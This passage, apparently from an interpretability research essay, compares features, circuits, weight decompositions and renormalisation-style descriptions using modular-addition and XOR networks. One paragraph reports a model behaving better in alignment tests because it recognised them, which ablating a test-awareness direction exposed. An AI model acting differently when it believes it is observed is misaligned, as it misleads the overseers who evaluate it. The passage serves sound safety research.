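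Many schemes are possible, so they might raise the same problem as SAEs that give different results. Physicists also have many schemes, and these often lead to the same large-scale predictions. If several ways of coarse-graining a network gave the same predictions about its behaviour, it wouldn't matter that they used different parts. In physics, this agreement typically depends on fixed points, and Greenspan and colleagues concede that there is no fundamental reason for networks to have the same structure. They also note that some formally valid schemes are useless. For a two-dimensional magnet, for example, dropping the extra long-range couplings makes the coarse description readable but no longer exact.

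A commenter on *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post from the same research effort, questioned whether networks are uniform enough for these methods. The commenter asked whether such an approach, given chemical measurements from every point inside a tiger, could reveal anything about its organs or only about its overall thermodynamics. The reply compared a network to a metal with impurities, where physicists can treat the few nearest impurities individually and the distant ones as statistical noise. Similarly, an explanation of one behaviour might combine a few specific circuits with a statistical background representing all the others.

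The evidence so far doesn't favour treating what an explanation leaves out as noise. Marks and colleagues found that removing the SAEs' errors severely disrupted their model.

Physicists also know of quantities that shrink under coarse-graining but still control large-scale behaviour, which they call dangerously irrelevant. A standard example is a magnet whose magnetisation m settles at the lowest point of

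F = −t m² + u m⁴

where t and u are positive. The minimum is at m² = t/(2u). With t = 0.02, the magnetisation is 1 when u = 0.01 and 10 when u = 0.0001. If we set u to zero because it is so small, F has no minimum at all and the theory predicts an infinite magnetisation. Greenspan and colleagues list this among the ways a scheme can fail, and recommend choosing observables that would expose the problem. That works if researchers already suspect what the small detail might affect. It offers less protection against a hidden behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

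### A guarantee for a real language model

In a small enough network, researchers can check the effect of discarding a feature on every input. Lin's modular-addition task has only 841 possible inputs. Gemma-3-270M has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which allows about 10³⁴⁷ texts of 64 tokens, so a guarantee covering all of them requires a proof.

Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous separation of scales in toy models and under restricted conditions, and hope to build from there. They accept that such guarantees may weaken in realistic settings and may be unattainable in some. Nothing published since then has brought a strict bound for a full language model noticeably closer. Researchers still lack an agreed scale, a proof method that works across dozens of layers, and formulas for many of the behaviours they most want to exclude.

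A statistical guarantee is more realistic, and the programme's stated aim has moved in that direction. *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, an account of a workshop in April 2026, refers to high-confidence statistical guarantees. Researchers could randomly sample inputs and changes to the discarded features, and count how often the observable moves by more than ε. If this never happens in a million independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in a million.

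At that rate, a model that answers a billion requests a day could still fail up to 3,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the requests the model will later receive, but someone trying to trigger a hidden behaviour will choose requests unlike the trials.

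## Whether the proposals can be combined

Modular addition, the task on which Lin tested the kernel method, is a good task for comparing the proposals. Researchers have analyzed networks trained on it in several ways, and the networks are small enough to check on every input.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and worked out how the network adds the rest. It represents each number as a point on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle 2πka/113. The network adds two numbers by adding their angles, which gives the sum modulo 113 because numbers that differ by 113 are at the same point on each circle.

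Addition modulo 7 works the same way, with 3 + 5 = 1. At frequency 1, each number is 51.4° further round than the last, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The cosine and sine of these angles are (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5. The cosine of the summed angle follows from

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

which gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62. That is the cosine of 51.4°, the position of 1, and a similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum, and adds up the scores from all the circles.

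| Possible answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer a lead of 0.38, and adding frequency 2 increases the lead to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, so one frequency is not enough in practice. Nanda and colleagues' main network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

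### Four accounts of the same network

A feature account treats directions in activation space as the basic unit of explanation. Nanda and colleagues found ten such directions in the activations of the MLP's 512 neurons, one for the cosine and one for the sine of the summed angle at each of five frequencies. When they kept only the part of the activations along these directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed that part, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than giving every answer the same probability.

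A Fourier transform of the weights, which breaks them down into waves, revealed the directions. An SAE might well have missed them, because all five frequencies contribute on nearly every input. For the vectors that represent single numbers, a dictionary with one latent per number would be sparser than a dictionary of waves. That dictionary would correctly list the 113 numbers but wouldn't explain how the network adds them.

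Whether a Fourier transform gives a simple description of a network depends on the choice of waves. Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to use nearly every frequency until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabelled each number by its discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into a form of addition. With the new labels, the networks use only a few frequencies. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5, and 3⁵ is 5.

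A circuit account starts with the path from the two input numbers to the answer. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons could each be described well by a single frequency, and that neurons sharing a frequency pass only that frequency on to the output. The circuit therefore has five parallel branches, one for each frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits seriously harmed performance, while removing all other frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

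Researchers found it harder to settle how each branch combines the two numbers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) argued that similar networks can learn two different algorithms: a "clock", which adds the angles as above, and a "pizza", which adds the two vectors and needs no multiplication. In the example, (−0.90, 0.43) plus (−0.22, −0.97) is (−1.12, −0.54), which points at 205.7°, halfway between the angles for 3 and 5. Doubling that angle gives 411.4°, which is equivalent to 51.4°, the clock's answer. When two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their vectors almost cancel, so a pizza branch gives a weaker answer for those pairs.

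Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a trained clock network and a trained pizza network from the earlier study and analysed whole groups of neurons instead of single ones. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points formed the disc that vector addition produces. They concluded that the clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. Nanda and colleagues' ten directions still hold, because they describe the neurons' activations after the non-linearity, but the explanation of how the network produces them changes.

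*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, proposed a common algorithm at a higher level. In this account, each frequency narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its circle, and the network outputs the number where these sets overlap. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

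In a parameter account, the primary units are rank-one pieces of the weight matrices. Nobody seems to have run an automated parameter decomposition on modular addition. But Nanda and colleagues did split one matrix by hand, the one that leads from the neurons to the 113 logits:

W ≈ Σₖ (pₖuₖᵀ + qₖvₖᵀ)

Here pₖ and qₖ are cosine and sine waves across the possible answers, and uₖ and vₖ are the corresponding input directions. The sum has ten rank-one terms, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the size of W. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similar match between single frequencies and parts of the output matrix in another type of network.

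An automated method might not find these ten pieces, because nearly every input needs all of them.

A scale-dependent account identifies which waves matter for a chosen quantity, within a chosen error. Lin's kernel method recovered many of the expected waves in smaller networks. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies how networks learn addition modulo 97. It applies renormalisation to the moment when they begin to generalise, using 30 training runs and treating training time and weight decay as the controls. Nobody seems to have coarse-grained a single network trained on this task and bounded what was lost.

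A theorem of McCracken and colleagues comes close to such a bound, although they don't present it as renormalisation. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random and n is the modulus. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113 and ρ = 0.95, six frequencies are enough for a lead of 0.1 per frequency, but a lead of 0.5 per frequency takes 17. The number of parts needed in the explanation therefore depends on the lead we require.

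Beyond modular addition, the proposals compare as follows.

| Unit | How researchers find it | What counts as success | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Train an SAE on activations | A few latents reconstruct each activation vector | Latents change with dictionary size, seed and penalty |
| Curved structure | Group latents, or fit a curve to labelled averages | Moving along the curve changes the output as expected | Researchers usually have to guess the variable first |
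| Circuit | Ablate or patch components | The circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself | Many circuits can pass, and some break when other parts return |
| Piece of the weights | Train rank-one pieces that add up to the weights | Unneeded pieces are removable in any combination | Longer searches find combinations that ruin the output |
| Scale-dependent description | Choose a scale, a cutoff and an observable | Discarded detail changes the observable by less than the error budget | No agreed scale, and no strict bound for a language model |

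### Translating between weights and activations

Features and circuits already come as a pair, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) presents them that way. Parameter decomposition could make the link between them more exact. Goodfire points out that decomposing the weights also implies a way to decompose the activations, because each rank-one piece reads one direction and writes another. In the modular-addition network, the piece pₖuₖᵀ reads a wave in the sum from the neurons and writes the matching wave across the answers, so describing the network by features or by parameters gives the same ten directions.

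The reverse translation is harder, because a feature's readout direction can differ from the direction it adds to the activations. Suppose one feature adds (1, 0) and another adds (0.6, 0.8). The dot product with (1, −0.75) is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. This vector therefore reads out the first feature without interference from the second, but its cosine similarity to (1, 0) is 0.8. A researcher who compared latents with weight pieces by cosine similarity alone could miss a perfect match.

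The two methods can also divide a network into different parts, and translating between them would reveal this difference without resolving it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Sharkey said that SAEs and parameter decomposition both aim to describe a network with as few objects as possible, but that the objects differ. The shortest list for activations may not match the shortest list for weights. In the coloured-shapes example, the weights might need separate pieces for colour and shape where the SAE has one "blue square" latent.

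### Stacking fine units into coarse ones

Another option is to treat fine units as the variables that a coarser description summarises. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* leaves the choice of components open by design, so the fine units could be latents, neurons or pieces of the weights.

A network trained on modular addition is a working example of such a stack. The 44 neurons for frequency 14 reduce to two numbers, a cosine and a sine. The other groups reduce in the same way, and a weighted sum of five cosine terms, one per frequency, accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. Replacing the real logits with this sum lowered the loss on pairs the network hadn't seen in training.

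Stacking coarser descriptions on finer ones can make some disagreements between the finer ones unimportant. For example, the clock and pizza networks looked different when compared neuron by neuron, but similar once researchers grouped the neurons. Something similar may be true of SAEs, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that change from one run to the next still cover much the same region of activation space.

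Mistakes in the fine units also affect the groups built from them, though. If an SAE's latents leave something out, no grouping of them can recover it. Groups can also describe something that the network doesn't compute. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues summed the activations in each group to see which inputs the group responds to most, and noted that the network never calculates this sum.

### Making the accounts predict the same interventions

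Researchers could also test the accounts against each other by choosing one set of changes to the network, using each account to predict the effects, and then making the changes. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists predictions of this kind among the ways to measure understanding.

Some intervention tests can hardly separate the feature, circuit and parameter accounts. Suppose we remove frequency 14 from the modular-addition network. We would erase two directions on a feature account, silence 44 neurons on a circuit account, and delete two rank-one pieces on a parameter account. All three accounts predict that the right answer will lose the part of its lead over other answers that came from frequency 14. The three interventions are nearly the same because each frequency has its own neurons. In a network whose features overlap, erasing one direction also changes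 the readings of others, so the predictions would differ more.

Rotating the sum's position on a circle is more informative than removing the circle. In the example modulo 7, moving the sum one place forward on only the frequency-1 circle leaves 1 as the answer, with a score of 1.62 against 0.78 for 2. Moving it one place forward on both circles changes the answer to 2. An account that lists four directions without pairing them into circles doesn't predict either result.

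Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make a related distinction between showing that a part matters and showing what it does. In their example from neuroscience, briefly silencing a particular brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The brief silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so it didn't isolate what the region does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a part is supposed to perform and predicting which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

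An account can describe a network correctly on every input the network receives and still fail on other inputs. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) studies the modulo-113 network with continuous inputs between the tokens. If the network multiplied complex numbers exactly, rotating one input slightly would rotate the result without distorting it. The paper reports distortion and, in places, a reversal of direction. Whether this counts against the Fourier account depends on whether the account was meant to cover inputs the network never receives.

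### Where the theories conflict

Hu and colleagues say that neurons, features, circuits and population-level patterns describe a network at different scales and don't exclude one another. The units are compatible, but some theories about them conflict. Under a theory of atoms, one decomposition is correct, while under a scale-relative theory, the question of which decomposition is correct has no answer until someone fixes an observable and an error budget.

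In Nanda and colleagues' network, for instance, the vectors for the input numbers contain six frequencies, but the later parts of the network make significant use of only five. A single correct list of features would either include the sixth frequency or omit it. On a scale-relative theory, the sixth frequency is relevant when the observable is the input vectors but not when it is the answer.

We could treat atoms as a special case, with the whole activation vector as the observable and almost no error allowed. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem assumes roughly this. The disagreement would then be about whether that choice deserves special status, which experiments could help settle. The atomic theory would be right for practical purposes if researchers coarse-grained one network for many different observables and kept finding parts of the same list of variables, and wrong if each observable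 needed new ones.

Fixing the observable and allowing no error may still leave more than one answer, which is a difficulty for both theories. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

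They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A neuron can often be read as more than one gate, depending on the threshold above which it counts as on. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. It is then an OR gate if the threshold is 0.25 and an AND gate if the threshold is 0.75. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations.

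Starting from the algorithm didn't help either. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects that each algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When each of the two hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

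These numbers probably overstate the problem for large models. The networks had far more capacity than XOR needs, and the circuits only had to work with the rest of the network switched off. Some of these circuits would fail the test used in adversarial parameter decomposition, which requires the removed parts to stay harmless in every combination. Others might be the same explanation when described more coarsely, like the clock and the pizza. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, because having one extra node is a weak reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They also reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

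### What causal evidence can support

If the evidence can't single out one explanation, researchers can still identify the set of explanations that fit it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call this set an equivalence class. For every claim about a network, they want researchers to state what quantity it concerns, which interventions would measure that quantity, and which explanations would fit the results equally well.

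Interpretability claims can be sorted into three levels, as with claims about why a model refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal from activations establishes an association. If changing the activations produces more refusals, that establishes an average effect over the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that jailbroke it. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. Showing that a circuit affects a behaviour also doesn't show that no other circuit could.

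In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, depending on how the researchers interpreted common verbs such as "encodes". They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

A unique answer isn't always necessary. In the modular-addition network, we can rotate the cosine and sine axes of a circle together and describe the same computation, so the evidence identifies the plane but not the axes. Removing a frequency requires only the plane. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may likewise require only the right subspace, while knowledge editing requires the individual directions. Identifying only what a task requires is a more modest goal than finding canonical units, and it lets researchers say how much non-uniqueness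 they can accept.

Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against evidence from finer and coarser levels. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, scientists could still read task variables from the activity of many neurons after excluding the neurons that individually responded to them. A study of only the selective neurons would have missed this. The history of research on modular addition also fits the advice well, because researchers settled the dispute over single neurons only when they looked at groups of them. But Hu and colleagues don't specify how much evidence from another level should make someone change units, so two careful teams could still choose different ones.

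### Choosing the unit that suits the task

A pragmatist would stop looking for the right unit and use whatever works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this position after being disappointed by progress towards full reverse-engineering. The team recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a larger safety goal, trying the simplest methods first, and adding complexity only when they fail.

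The team's main example is an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers did not need a full account of the model, or a theory of its basic units, to find out that the original score was misleading.

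Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task is informative only if what the method found also matters outside that task. They point to edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data. Leo Gao similarly argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that future models may be very different from current ones, and that a method is more likely to keep working, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if researchers know why it works.

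The pragmatists acknowledge this risk. They warn that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and they recommend looking constantly for such gaps. They also have a good counterexample to the idea that readable units guarantee generalisation. The team expected classifiers built from a few readable SAE latents to generalise better to new data, but for the most part they didn't.

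A commenter on Gao's post argues that being certain of an explanation would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model, which seems impossible. The commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic if researchers settle for explanations that are only more robust than the alternatives. Gao accepts that full understanding may be out of reach, and says that every current method scores zero on the strongest available tests.

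The objection about generalisation still seems logically right, and modular addition shows what understanding can add. From about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400 of training, the network's performance on new pairs of numbers barely changed. But when Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five key frequencies from its output, they could see the general algorithm forming during that time. Test performance alone would not have revealed this until the sudden improvement that followed. However, the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to keep, and they could not predict when the improvement would come.
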